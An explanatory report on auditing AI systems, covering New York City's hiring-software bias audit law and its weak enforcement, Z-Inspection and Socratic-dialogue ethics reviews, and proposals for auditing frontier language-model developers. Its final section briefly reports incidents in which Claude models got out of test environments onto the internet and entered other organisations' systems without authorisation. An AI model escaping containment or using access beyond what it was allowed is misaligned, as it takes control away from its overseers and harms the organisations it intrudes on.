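Hiring software is harder for outsiders to test than software that analyzes faces, because a rejected applicant cannot see how it ranked the other applicants. Since 5 July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred some employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year.

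The City Council passed the law in late 2021, and it was the first anywhere to require such audits of commercial software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them. The department postponed the law's start twice while it revised the rules.

### What employers have to do

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools". The definition quoted in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* covers tools that use machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. DCWP's rules limit this phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

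Whether the law applies therefore depends on how an employer uses the software. Suppose two employers rent the same program for ranking applicants. One interviews the top 20, so it needs an audit. The other says its recruiters give the ranking no more weight than the résumé, so it doesn't need an audit and its applicants don't get the law's protection.

Besides arranging the yearly audit, an employer with a covered tool must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains. The notice must reach candidates ten business days before the employer uses the tool, name the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses, and explain how to request a different selection process. DLA Piper describes candidates as having a right to "opt out", but Groves, Metcalf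 and colleagues point out in *Auditing Work* (2024) that the employer has to offer an alternative only if another law requires one, for example to accommodate a disability.

The rules apply to employers of every size, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, but only for jobs located in the city. These include remote jobs attached to a city office. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement, so the maximum penalty is unclear. A single violation that continued for a year could bring fines of up to $547,500.

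All these duties fall on the employer, although most employers rent the software from a vendor. The city has authority over local employers but not over vendors based elsewhere. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the outcome, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the employer.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in the audit, as in the pymetrics audit, is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 80 women, the rates are 0.40 and 0.30, and the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. The auditor calculates a ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. Unlike the pymetrics audit, the New York audit therefore covers Black women as a separate group. It does not cover age or disability.

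The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can continue to use a tool with a ratio of 0.75, or one with a ratio of 0.2, as long as it publishes the figure.

The four-fifths rule, which pymetrics applied to its own models, comes from federal guidelines. Under these guidelines, agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", a disadvantage that can be unlawful even if nobody intended it. The tool in the example has a ratio below 0.8, but selecting two more women would raise it to 0.81. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits* that the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

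An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 obeys the city but gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. Federal agencies may now be less likely to act on such evidence. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that a federal memo from June 2026 argued that enforcement against unintended disparities contradicts the main federal law on job discrimination. Private lawsuits could still cost an employer far more than the city's fines.

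When a tool scores applicants without selecting any, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, all from the audit firm Holistic AI, argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, giving a perfect impact ratio of 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 16 men and 4 women, women still get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate.

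The required calculations are routine enough for software to streamline them, as Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. Some auditors check more than an employer needs to comply with the law. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* sets out criteria for New York audits that also cover governance and risk assessment, because a purely mathematical test misses some of the ways a tool can harm applicants.

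### Why a missing report does not prove a breach

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to find out how many employers were following the law. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, as a keen applicant might, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers about anything the students had missed. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Most of the employers hire Cornell graduates, so the sample is weak evidence about, for instance, warehouse or restaurant jobs.

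Some of the employers had no vacancies in New York at the time. But even among the 267 that did, only 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice.

These figures do not prove that any particular employer broke the law, although they look like widespread noncompliance. If the students found no report, the employer might not use such software, might have decided that its software is not covered, or might have posted the report somewhere they did not look. If they found no notice, the employer might have emailed it to applicants, which the students could not see because they did not apply. Under other explanations, the employer would be in breach. It might never have heard of the law, might be using a tool while it looks for an auditor, or might have kept its audit secret.

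Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot treat missing evidence of compliance as evidence of a breach. Outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply but cannot calculate a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit report with a long disclaimer saying its tool was not covered.

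The search also showed that the documents were of little use to applicants. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for a report, often without success. None of the reports explained the figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. The reports also gave no figures for human recruiters, so an applicant worried about a ratio of 0.75 could not tell whether a person would be fairer.

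### What the published audits reveal

The published audit reports are probably a favourable selection. In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for the companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, violate the rule. Several of these auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Another employer had taken down a report with two low ratios before the students began their search.

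Gerchick and colleagues later collected a larger set of 116 audits, which employers and vendors had published in 44 reports by November 2024. They found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier result, because an audit contains many ratios and a single low ratio is enough to include it in the 53%. Some low ratios may also be due to chance, since if only ten people from a group apply, selecting one more of them raises the group's rate by ten percentage points.

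A bigger problem is that many applicants do not state their sex or race. Auditors leave these people out of the calculation, and 83% of the audits reported such gaps. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and 40 more applicants do not state their sex. The published ratio for women is 0.9. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them, women's selection rate would be 45 out of 140, or 0.32, and the ratio would be 0.64.

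Gerchick and colleagues made this worst-case calculation wherever an audit disclosed the number of missing people, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants, the share fell to 28%. The published figures are therefore much less certain than they look, but the 70% is not an estimate of how many tools discriminate.

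The rules let auditors omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The reports in the Cornell study left out 20% of the ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous people.

The rules allow auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so the data in an employer's published audit may come mostly or entirely from applicants to other companies. Those employers may have set different cut-off scores. If there is too little real data, auditors can use test data, and in one audit they generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores tend to show equal treatment whatever the real tool does.

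### How auditors found the work

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. They invited 42 people, and not every firm with published audits agreed to take part. The interviewees generally liked the law's aims but thought it badly flawed. One called it "the first pancake", meaning a first attempt that was bound to turn out badly but had to come before others.

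The auditors' most practical difficulty was getting data. The employer has to provide the audit, but the vendor often holds the records and has no duty to share them. Vendors worried about trade secrets and sensitive information, and nondisclosure agreements with their customers sometimes blocked access. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary and had to be "kind of aggressive" to get what was needed. AstraZeneca's auditors had met the same obstacle, but New York's auditors could not leave a gap in their results, because the law requires a figure.

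Some clients had never collected data on sex or ethnicity and believed their tools therefore could not be biased. The rules forbid auditors from inferring these characteristics, but interviewees said this still happened, often from applicants' names. In one case, a client with no gender data assumed an even split because the US population is about half male and half female. Auditors also had wide discretion over which records to use. One said an auditor acting in bad faith could easily "pick rows that would give stellar results".

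The definition of a covered tool caused trouble earlier in the process, when clients wanted to know whether they needed an audit at all. Interviewees who knew how the city had drafted the law said that vendors and large employers had lobbied for a narrow definition. In public comments on the final draft, civil society groups often asked DCWP to drop the words "substantially assist", which they feared would let employers exempt themselves. Industry wanted to keep the words, and they remained.

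Interviewees also disagreed about independence. For some early audits, employers used another department of their own company and considered it independent enough. Several auditors helped clients prepare their data or advised them on reducing bias. One said working closely with clients on their data made the audit better. Others thought an auditor should only assess, and two refused to call themselves auditors because they gave advice. In American financial auditing, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 prohibits auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Local Law 144 has no such rule, and some interviewees found the additional services more lucrative than the audits.

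Groves and colleagues conclude that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime. Their evidence is strongest on what auditors experienced and weaker on how often each problem occurred, because 17 volunteers cannot represent a whole industry. Auditors also have a commercial interest in broader laws and better access, but they had little reason to invent stories of poor practice in their own trade.

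### The state's audit of the city agency

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, published an audit of how DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and judged the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

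The 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller's staff did not have the final say on whether an employer had broken the law. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and gains from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper, which advises employers, gives the same figures.

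The comparison probably understates the problem. The 32 companies came from lists, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, of companies that had published audits. Companies that used covered tools but published nothing were therefore excluded. The city's inspectors had missed most of the possible faults even in the cases that were easiest to check.

DCWP mainly waited for complaints, but the Comptroller found that its complaints system did not work. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, and 75% of those about hiring software never reached DCWP. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer. DCWP had also made little use of its own formal procedures or of the city's technology office, which could have helped it understand the audits.

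DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had forced it to rely on complaints. The first point is unconvincing because a shortage of complaints is very weak evidence that employers comply. Applicants can rarely tell whether an employer's software is covered, and most of those who tried to complain by telephone might have failed to reach the agency.

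DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to train staff, track complaints, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the software. But it declined to research why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. These refusals would leave the main weakness, the reliance on complaints, in place. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely used it. If Timko and Schmidt are right, DCWP could look for violations more actively without new legislation.

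### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP changed direction under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. By April 2026, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) was advising companies to reassess how they complied with the city's rules. In October the City Council held a hearing on AI, and The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws.

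The agency now has more money and staff, and a division for research and data analysis, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before DCWP contacts them. This addresses one of the reasons the agency gave for relying on complaints. However, its recent initiatives range from subscription fees to personalised prices, and it does not appear to have announced a fine under Local Law 144. A tougher agency may still deter employers from breaking the law, but there is no public evidence yet that it has made more of them carry out audits.

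### Whether hiring has changed

The law's clearest effect so far is that some employers have stopped using the software. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some in New York avoided the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using the tools for jobs in the city but still used them elsewhere. Others may have given the software's scores less weight so that the law would not apply. This could be a real return to human judgement or only a change in how they describe their procedure.

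Hiring without software is not necessarily fairer. The people who read the fictitious résumés in the 2004 experiment discriminated without any algorithm. If an employer replaces a biased tool with a more biased recruiter, applicants are worse off, and Local Law 144 does not require an audit of the recruiter.

Audits may also have changed how some companies think about their tools. One auditor told Groves and colleagues about clients who first denied a bad result, then despaired and finally accepted it. The auditor thought the law had made clients discuss responsible AI and document their systems. Wright and colleagues expect the law to work mainly by making employers consider whether they need the software. But as at AstraZeneca, more discussion does not show that any system became fairer.

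The published audits cannot settle the question. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the later reports appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier ones, and others combined old and new data. Without version numbers, readers could not tell whether a vendor had changed the tool. An impact ratio could rise from 0.78 to 0.84 because the tool improved, because different people applied or because the auditor chose different records.

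A better test would compare what happens to similar applicants for jobs inside and outside the city, ideally with records from before July 2023. No such study appears to exist. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires research into how automated tools affect employees.

### Faults of this law and faults of mandates

Better drafting could correct many of the law's faults. Wright and colleagues would extend it to any system that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight an employer claims to give the result. Outsiders who knew that an employer used such a system could then treat a missing report as a sign of a breach. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit their audits to a public register and keep old ones available. Lawmakers with wider authority than a city could also place duties on vendors, as the EU's AI Act does through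 its conformity assessments. Fisher Phillips describes proposals in the New York State legislature that would close the loophole for tools that do not play a predominant role and let applicants sue vendors.

A law can also directly prohibit discrimination by software. Amendments to Illinois's human rights act that took effect in January 2026 do this, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). An audit under such a law would provide evidence about whether an employer had broken it, whereas New York City's local rule requires nothing further once the audit results are published.

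Even a well-drafted mandate would leave other problems. As long as employers choose and pay their auditors, they can pick lenient ones, and a legal requirement brings in clients who want only the certificate. Wright and colleagues point to research on air pollution that found third-party auditors had reported false data. A public body could assign the auditors instead, but it would need money and expertise, and DCWP struggled even to review 32 finished audits.

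A pass mark would attach consequences to audit results, but it would also make manipulation more tempting. An auditor with discretion over the data could often move a ratio from 0.78 to 0.81. Lawmakers who add a pass mark therefore also need rules on which records auditors must use, how they treat missing data and who checks their work.

A test of a single tool can also miss discrimination in the hiring process as a whole. Cen and Alur note that New York's rules do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the entire decision. Suppose the software selects women at 85% of the men's rate, and the recruiters who interview the remaining candidates do the same. Each stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, but women are hired at about 72% of the men's rate. A law could require an audit of the whole process, though this would cost more and employers would have to keep records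 of decisions by people as well as software.

The conflict between openness and liability is the hardest to remove. If a published audit can be used as evidence in court, employers have a reason to avoid audits, hide the results or claim an exemption. Lawmakers could protect employers that publish honestly from being sued over the results, which would probably lead to more reports. But rejected applicants then couldn't use the evidence that the law was supposed to give them.

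## Reviews run as structured dialogue: Z-Inspection and Socratic dialogue

New York's auditors have to produce a figure, but no figure can settle whether an emergency dispatcher should be free to ignore a computer's warning, or how far a bank should let software decide whom to suspect. Some reviewers bring people together to reason through such questions in a fixed order.

Z-Inspection, one of these methods, began in late 2018 as a university research project. Vetter, Amann and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice*, write that a team of computer scientists wanted to assess a real AI system against the EU's ethics guidelines. They could examine the technology but lacked the expertise to judge how it suited its field or to recognise all its ethical implications, so they brought in ethicists and other specialists. The participants now come from many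 countries and professions. They take no money from the organisation under review, which is free to ignore their advice.

An expert group set up by the European Commission published the guidelines in April 2019. They list seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. The group also issued a checklist for self-assessment, but Vetter and colleagues found that some of it did not apply to the systems they reviewed. For example, many of its robustness questions concern cyber attacks, but those systems ran on devices without an internet connection.

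### The procedure

Z-Inspection has three phases: set-up, assess and resolve. In the set-up phase, the organisers check for conflicts of interest. *Z-inspection*, an early description by Zicari, van Halem and Bassett, rules out a review if the inspectors have a conflict of interest with the organisation or if the team fails a check for bias, but a conflict with a maker of auditing tools only restricts which tools they may use. The organisers also establish who asked for the review, what will happen to the results and how to treat trade secrets. They then choose experts to suit the case and decide how much of the system's surroundings to include.

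The assess phase has four tasks. The team first writes scenarios of use, which describe the people involved, what each wants and what happens at each step. Participants then name possible problems in their own words. They look especially for tensions, where pursuing one value damages another, for example when a developer needs more personal data to make a system more accurate. Next, they link each problem to the EU's principles and requirements, which requires them to agree on common terms. Finally, they check claims about the system against evidence and revise their list.

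In the resolve phase, the team suggests trade-offs and makes recommendations. It may also monitor the system over time, since a system that meets the requirements at launch may later fail to meet them.

The full procedure appeared in *Z-Inspection®* (2021). Over about two years, the group used it on four medical systems and on one that uses satellite images to monitor the health of heather fields.

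### A system that listens to emergency calls

One of the medical systems belonged to Copenhagen's emergency call centre, where dispatchers were missing about a quarter of the cardiac arrests that happened outside hospital. A patient's chance of survival falls by roughly 10% with every minute without resuscitation. The software transcribes each call and alerts the dispatcher if the words suggest a cardiac arrest. The dispatcher can act on the alert or ignore it.

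Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021), in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, describe two earlier studies of the software. On 108,607 recorded calls from 2014, it took a median of 44 seconds to recognise a cardiac arrest, compared with 54 for the dispatchers, although more of its alerts were false. In a later randomised trial with 5,242 calls, the software again recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, but seeing its alerts did not significantly improve the dispatchers' own recognition. The call centre had put the software into regular use in autumn 2020, before the trial's results came out.

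About 30 people took part in the assessment, including philosophers, doctors, lawyers, social scientists, engineers and patient representatives. In the general meetings, the Copenhagen researchers presented the system, the other participants questioned them, and the group linked the questions to the EU guidelines. The participants then split into four working groups: ethics; law and healthcare; healthcare; and machine learning. The groups worked separately so that one view would not influence everyone, then merged their results in a workshop. The paper does not mention any dispatchers among the participants, although the main puzzle was why the alerts had not helped dispatchers.

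The team was more independent of the company that made the software than of the call centre. Zicari and colleagues call it an "independent team" but also describe the work as a self-assessment done jointly with the system's owner. Stig Nikolaj Blomberg, who led the project to develop the system, is a co-author and approved the final text, as did a colleague from the same emergency service. The conflict-of-interest check applied to the outside experts. Company employees also co-wrote the pymetrics paper, but no payment was involved in this assessment. Vetter and colleagues report that system owners took part in all five early assessments.

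The team kept the software company out of the discussions and signed no nondisclosure agreement with it. This protected the experts from the company's influence but also prevented them from examining the model. They did obtain anonymised data from the trial and reproduced its findings.

### From open discussion to common terms

The participants found problems easily, but Zicari and colleagues write that without some structure "we would have discussed interminably". Each participant therefore used a short form to describe a problem and link it to the guidelines. The table shows four of the ten issues on the final list.

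| Issue | EU principle | Requirement | Narrower heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is unclear whether the alert advises dispatchers or controls them | Respect for human autonomy | Human agency and oversight | Human agency and autonomy |
| The training calls may not cover enough languages, accents and voices | Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoidance of unfair bias |
| False alarms could draw ambulances away from other patients | Prevention of harm | Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy |
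| Dispatchers cannot see what triggered an alert | Explicability | Transparency | Explainability |

Zicari and colleagues acknowledge that this step sacrificed some ethical nuance. It let a large group reach a joint result, but the call centre cannot tell from the headings what to do. "Accuracy", for instance, leaves open how many false alarms are acceptable.

The team also listed nine tensions and sorted them by how avoidable they were. A "true dilemma" would arise in any AI system with the same task, a "dilemma in practice" comes from the features of this particular system, and a "false dilemma" has a known technical solution. The team classed eight of the nine as true dilemmas, which seems too many. For example, it classed the tension between fairness and accuracy as a true dilemma because biased training data may make the software fail some minorities. But that is a fault in this system's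 data, and the team itself recommended better data. The label matters because an operator who believes a conflict is unavoidable has less reason to look for a solution.

### Where the experts disagreed

The published assessment merges the participants' views, so readers cannot tell who held which opinion or how many agreed. It does include opposing arguments on several points.

The most serious disagreement was over whether dispatchers should be free to ignore an alert. One argument was that the software recognises more cardiac arrests than people do, so making dispatchers follow it would save lives, and that it makes no difference to the patient whether a person or a machine made the mistake. The opposing argument was that people should keep control of such decisions, and that dispatchers who always defer to a machine may lose their skills and sense of responsibility.

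Fewer than one in five alerts in the trial were correct, which weakens the argument for obedience. If dispatchers had to follow 100 alerts, they would treat more than 80 people as cardiac arrest patients by mistake. Some of these people might receive chest compressions they did not need, although a conscious person would probably resist. Sending ambulances to the wrong patients could do more harm. Whether obedience would save lives overall depends on how many correct alerts dispatchers now ignore and how scarce ambulances are, and the assessment does not estimate either.

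The participants also discussed whether the software was biased. Its data came mostly from older men, which some saw as a risk of discrimination. Others replied that older men have cardiac arrests most often, so the data might reflect reality. Both could be right, since data that match the patient population can still include too few women for the software to work well for them. Comparing the share of cardiac arrests the software misses in each group would show whether this is the case. The Copenhagen researchers had noticed more misses when callers did not speak Danish or had a heavy dialect, but the assessment gives no miss rates by group.

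The alerts failed to help, possibly because dispatchers distrusted them, overlooked them or grew tired of false alarms. Another suggestion was that the dispatchers, who had helped to design the alert, might have avoided a design that would put pressure on them.

### What the experts advised, and what happened next

Zicari and colleagues made five preliminary recommendations to the call centre:

1. Help dispatchers understand the software's predictions, for example by showing which words triggered an alert.
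2. Train the software on more representative calls, or tell dispatchers when not to rely on it.
3. Involve possible future patients and callers in redesigning the system.
4. Study how the dispatchers' questions affect the software's accuracy, and adapt the two to each other.
5. Ask the authorities whether the software needs certification as a medical device.

The team issued this advice before the fourth task, checking claims against evidence, and the lack of checking shows in the first recommendation. It treats the dispatchers' lack of trust as an established cause of the trial's disappointing result, although earlier in the paper this is only one hypothesis. It also suggests that explanations could mention breath sounds, but the developers had made the final version disregard background noise because passing buses and dragged chairs had caused false alarms.

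The paper does not report what the call centre did with the advice. Zicari and colleagues concede that they cannot guarantee an organisation will follow their recommendations, though they expect those that volunteer to be open to change. The call centre does not appear to have published a response. In an undated promotional article, *Capital Region of Denmark using AI to improve patient care*, Corti describes the Copenhagen service using the company's software for cardiac arrests and less critical calls. This use does not show whether the service adopted any of the five recommendations.

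### A Socratic dialogue at a Dutch bank

Most of the Z-Inspection team came from outside the organisation. In a Socratic dialogue, a facilitator helps a group examine a difficult experience from the participants' own work. Wilders, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and Dobbe studied one at a Dutch bank in *The Socratic Dialogue as a Method for Virtue Ethics in AI*, presented at the 2025 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society. Virtue ethics concerns the character and judgement people need to act well, more than the rules they should follow.

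Seven employees volunteered: four data scientists, two legal specialists and an expert in compliance and ethics. All had worked with AI that monitors transactions for signs of fraud or terrorism. The session lasted about two and a half hours, and the researchers hired an outside facilitator to lead it. It had five phases:

1. The group chose a question that facts and laws cannot answer: "To what extent do we want a machine to track down crime?"
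2. Each person described a real experience of moral doubt. The group voted for one and questioned the person about it to establish exactly what had happened. The facilitator cut short any opinions or advice.
3. Everyone imagined being in that person's place at the hardest moment and described what they would feel, think and do.
4. The participants formed judgements about how to act and tested them on one another.
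5. They looked for the value that mattered most in the case.

The group chose the experience of a legal specialist who had taken a call from a customer whose account the bank had frozen. The customer had an Arabic surname and had donated to an Islamic foundation. Bank procedure required the specialist to tell her that the freeze was related to terrorism and transfer the call immediately. The customer's explanation sounded plausible, but when the specialist consulted a manager, the manager upheld the instruction. The specialist later learned that the customer had done nothing wrong.

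The participants reacted differently to the story. One data scientist would have supported the procedure and not felt so bad about it. Another would have wanted to protect the customer from the system and asked, "How often is something really wrong in these cases?" The researchers later condensed the session notes into 24 short rules, some of which conflict. One rule is that empathy is important in judging whether someone is a criminal, while another is that empathy should play a role only when the machine is uncertain. The method does not require agreement, but the group agreed on human dignity as the central value.

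### What the dialogue changed

Wilders and colleagues conclude that the dialogue helped the participants develop justice, care, honesty, responsibility, practical wisdom and fortitude (the strength to act ethically under pressure). Their evidence shows only that seven people explained their disagreements with care over an afternoon's worth of discussion. The researchers inferred the virtues from what the participants said; the participants did not name them. Nobody measured the participants' attitudes before and after the session, and the paper reports no follow-up. The session was also a poor test of fortitude because the facilitator encouraged disagreement, whereas fortitude matters most when a manager wants people to stay silent.

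Wilders and colleagues name four limits of the method. It takes two to three hours, which busy companies may consider excessive. It depends on a skilled facilitator. Some people dislike having their views questioned, and if the company forces them to attend, the dialogue may become a formality. Junior staff may be afraid to challenge their superiors, so the researchers suggest leaving senior managers out of early sessions.

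Leaving managers out may make the conversation more honest, but it also excludes the people who can change the procedure. The specialist in the story had already raised doubts with a manager. More practice in moral reflection would not have helped the customer while the bank's rules left the specialist no discretion. Wilders and colleagues accept that dialogue alone cannot remove such barriers.

A Socratic dialogue is not an audit under the 2021 definition, because the group does not compare the system with an agreed baseline, but it can suggest what an auditor should test. The bank could answer the data scientist's question numerically by comparing the rates at which it wrongly suspects customers with Arabic surnames and all other customers. The paper does not report that anyone at the bank did this.

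### Open questions with fixed ratings

*Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) introduced the Impact-AI method, which combines open interviews with fixed criteria. The method is mainly for projects that claim to use AI "for good", for instance to protect wildlife, and its baseline is public interest and sustainability. The researchers developed it at a Berlin institute with Greenpeace and another non-profit organisation, and also drew on Z-Inspection (Zicari, 2022, *How to Assess Trustworthy AI in Practice*).

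The auditors first read the project's documents, speak to independent experts in its field and adapt the interview questions. They then hold at least four interviews, which cover 68 topics and 218 questions. The project's organisational lead answers questions about its purpose, decision-making and effects on society. A technical lead answers questions about the model, the data, energy use and possible harms. If the auditors consider it necessary, they also interview users and affected people.

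Afterwards, the auditors analyse the transcripts and rate the project against 32 criteria on a five-step scale from green to red. The ratings should show the project's owners what to improve and give the public a basis for debate. They do not certify that the project is legal, and the researchers consider legal audits necessary as well.

The interviews leave room for unexpected answers, as the open questions in AstraZeneca's audit did, while the ratings make projects easier to compare. But this method involves less dialogue than the other two because the auditors decide on the ratings after the interviews. The number of questions also limits discussion, since there would be about two minutes per question if the four interviews lasted two hours each. The two leads have good reason to present their project favourably, and the auditors depend heavily on what they say. Züger and colleagues hope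 to add experiments on models and data where they can get access.

The ratings may also vary between auditors. Züger and colleagues still plan to describe the best and worst cases for each criterion, and they do not report whether two auditors working independently would give a project the same colour. When they submitted the paper, they had carried out two audits and planned to apply the method to 15 projects. They do not report the results of those two audits or any changes that followed, so it is too early to tell whether the method improves anything.

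### Who feels free to criticise

All these methods depend on people saying what they think. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied what stops them. They use the term "license to critique" for the freedom to raise concerns, including ones a company's standards do not mention. They recruited 16 people from three company teams and one activist group. Each team played a 90-minute card game called *What Could Go Wrong?*, in which players combine an AI product with an unexpected user or event and discuss the possible harm. All but one of the players then gave individual interviews comparing the game with ethics discussions at work.

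Company employees described several reasons for holding back. One woman had heard that she was "too negative at work" and now saved her objections for the issues she felt most strongly about. Another participant said she would not bring up worker exploitation or the surveillance software on company laptops with managers in the room. A woman without an engineering background doubted her judgement when an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed wrong. However, members of one ethics team who played with their manager said they could speak freely.

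Teams also dismissed concerns as "out of scope", which let colleagues set a problem aside without arguing that it wasn't real. Time pressure, the search for technical fixes and the companies' own review forms narrowed the discussion further. One participant said the forms covered specific matters, such as the use of protected demographic data, more than wider effects on society. A fixed list can help employees raise the issues on it but make other issues seem illegitimate.

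The game loosened some of these restrictions. One man's team often discussed safety, but during the game he told them for the first time that he had worked on a robot that killed its operator. But people could speak freely largely because the game had no consequences for their own products. A participant who had seen similar exercises said that people became defensive as soon as the conversation turned to their own projects. Widder and colleagues conclude that such games are unlikely to change products directly, though they may help employees find allies for later efforts.

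The study is small, and many teams were reluctant to give the researchers access, so it may under-represent teams where criticism is hardest. It still suggests caution about the bank's dialogue, because the participants discussed a past case from another department, which was probably easier than criticising a system they were still building. The Impact-AI interviews have a different weakness, since auditors are most likely to interview project leads and may never meet junior staff who have doubts.

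### Changed opinions and changed systems

None of these publications documents a change to an AI system that resulted from the discussion. They record new insights, recommendations and things colleagues confided in each other, which may or may not improve the system. To show an effect, reviewers would have to describe the system before the discussion, record which suggestions the owner adopted and then test the system again.

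Even a real change to a system may not help anyone. In a trial in Copenhagen, dispatchers received alerts from software that recognised more cardiac arrests than they did, yet their own recognition did not significantly improve. To test the experts' first recommendation, the call centre could run a similar trial, showing the words that triggered an alert on a random half of calls and only the alert on the rest, then comparing how many cardiac arrests the dispatchers recognised. With about 1,000 cardiac arrests a year, the trial might have to be long to detect a small improvement, but it would show whether the recommendation helped patients.

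## Audits of the companies that build the most capable models

The software in Copenhagen's call centre has one task, so reviewers can check how well it performs that task and which callers it fails. People use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for many tasks, including writing code, translating letters and asking about their symptoms, and other companies build the same model into their own products.

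Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, explain why existing audit methods work poorly for large language models. Developers usually train such a model first on a vast collection of text, which gives it general abilities. They or their customers then adapt it to particular uses with far fewer examples. An auditor who tests the model before it is adapted has to guess how people will use it, and its performance on a particular task is often unpredictable even if its overall performance may be predictable. An auditor who waits for the finished product may be unable to see how the original developer trained the model, a problem AstraZeneca's auditors also had with purchased software. It is also unsettled whether the original developer or the company that adapted the model should be responsible when something goes wrong.

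### Three layers of audit

Mökander and colleagues therefore propose audits at three levels:

- A governance audit examines the provider, meaning the company that develops and distributes the model.
- A model audit tests the model itself, after its initial training and before its release.
- An application audit examines a product built on the model.

The three audits have to be coordinated because the results at each level serve as evidence at the others. Suppose an employer buys a tool that summarises job applications and runs on a general-purpose model. The governance auditor establishes what the model's provider recorded about its training data and which uses the provider warns against. The model auditor uses these records to choose tests, and finds that the model tends to describe women's achievements in weaker terms than men's. The application auditor then knows to check whether the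 summaries reduce women's chances with this employer. If they do, the finding goes back to the provider, whose other customers may have the same problem. New York's law on hiring software has no mechanism for sending findings back to the provider, since its duties fall only on the employer.

The 2023 paper does not cover who should carry out the audits or how to make a provider act on them. It also schedules the model audit just before release, which would come too late for some of the incidents of 2026, in which models caused trouble while their developers were still testing them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents.

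### A proposal to audit whole companies

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, discusses who should audit and on what terms. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would use information that the company does not publish.

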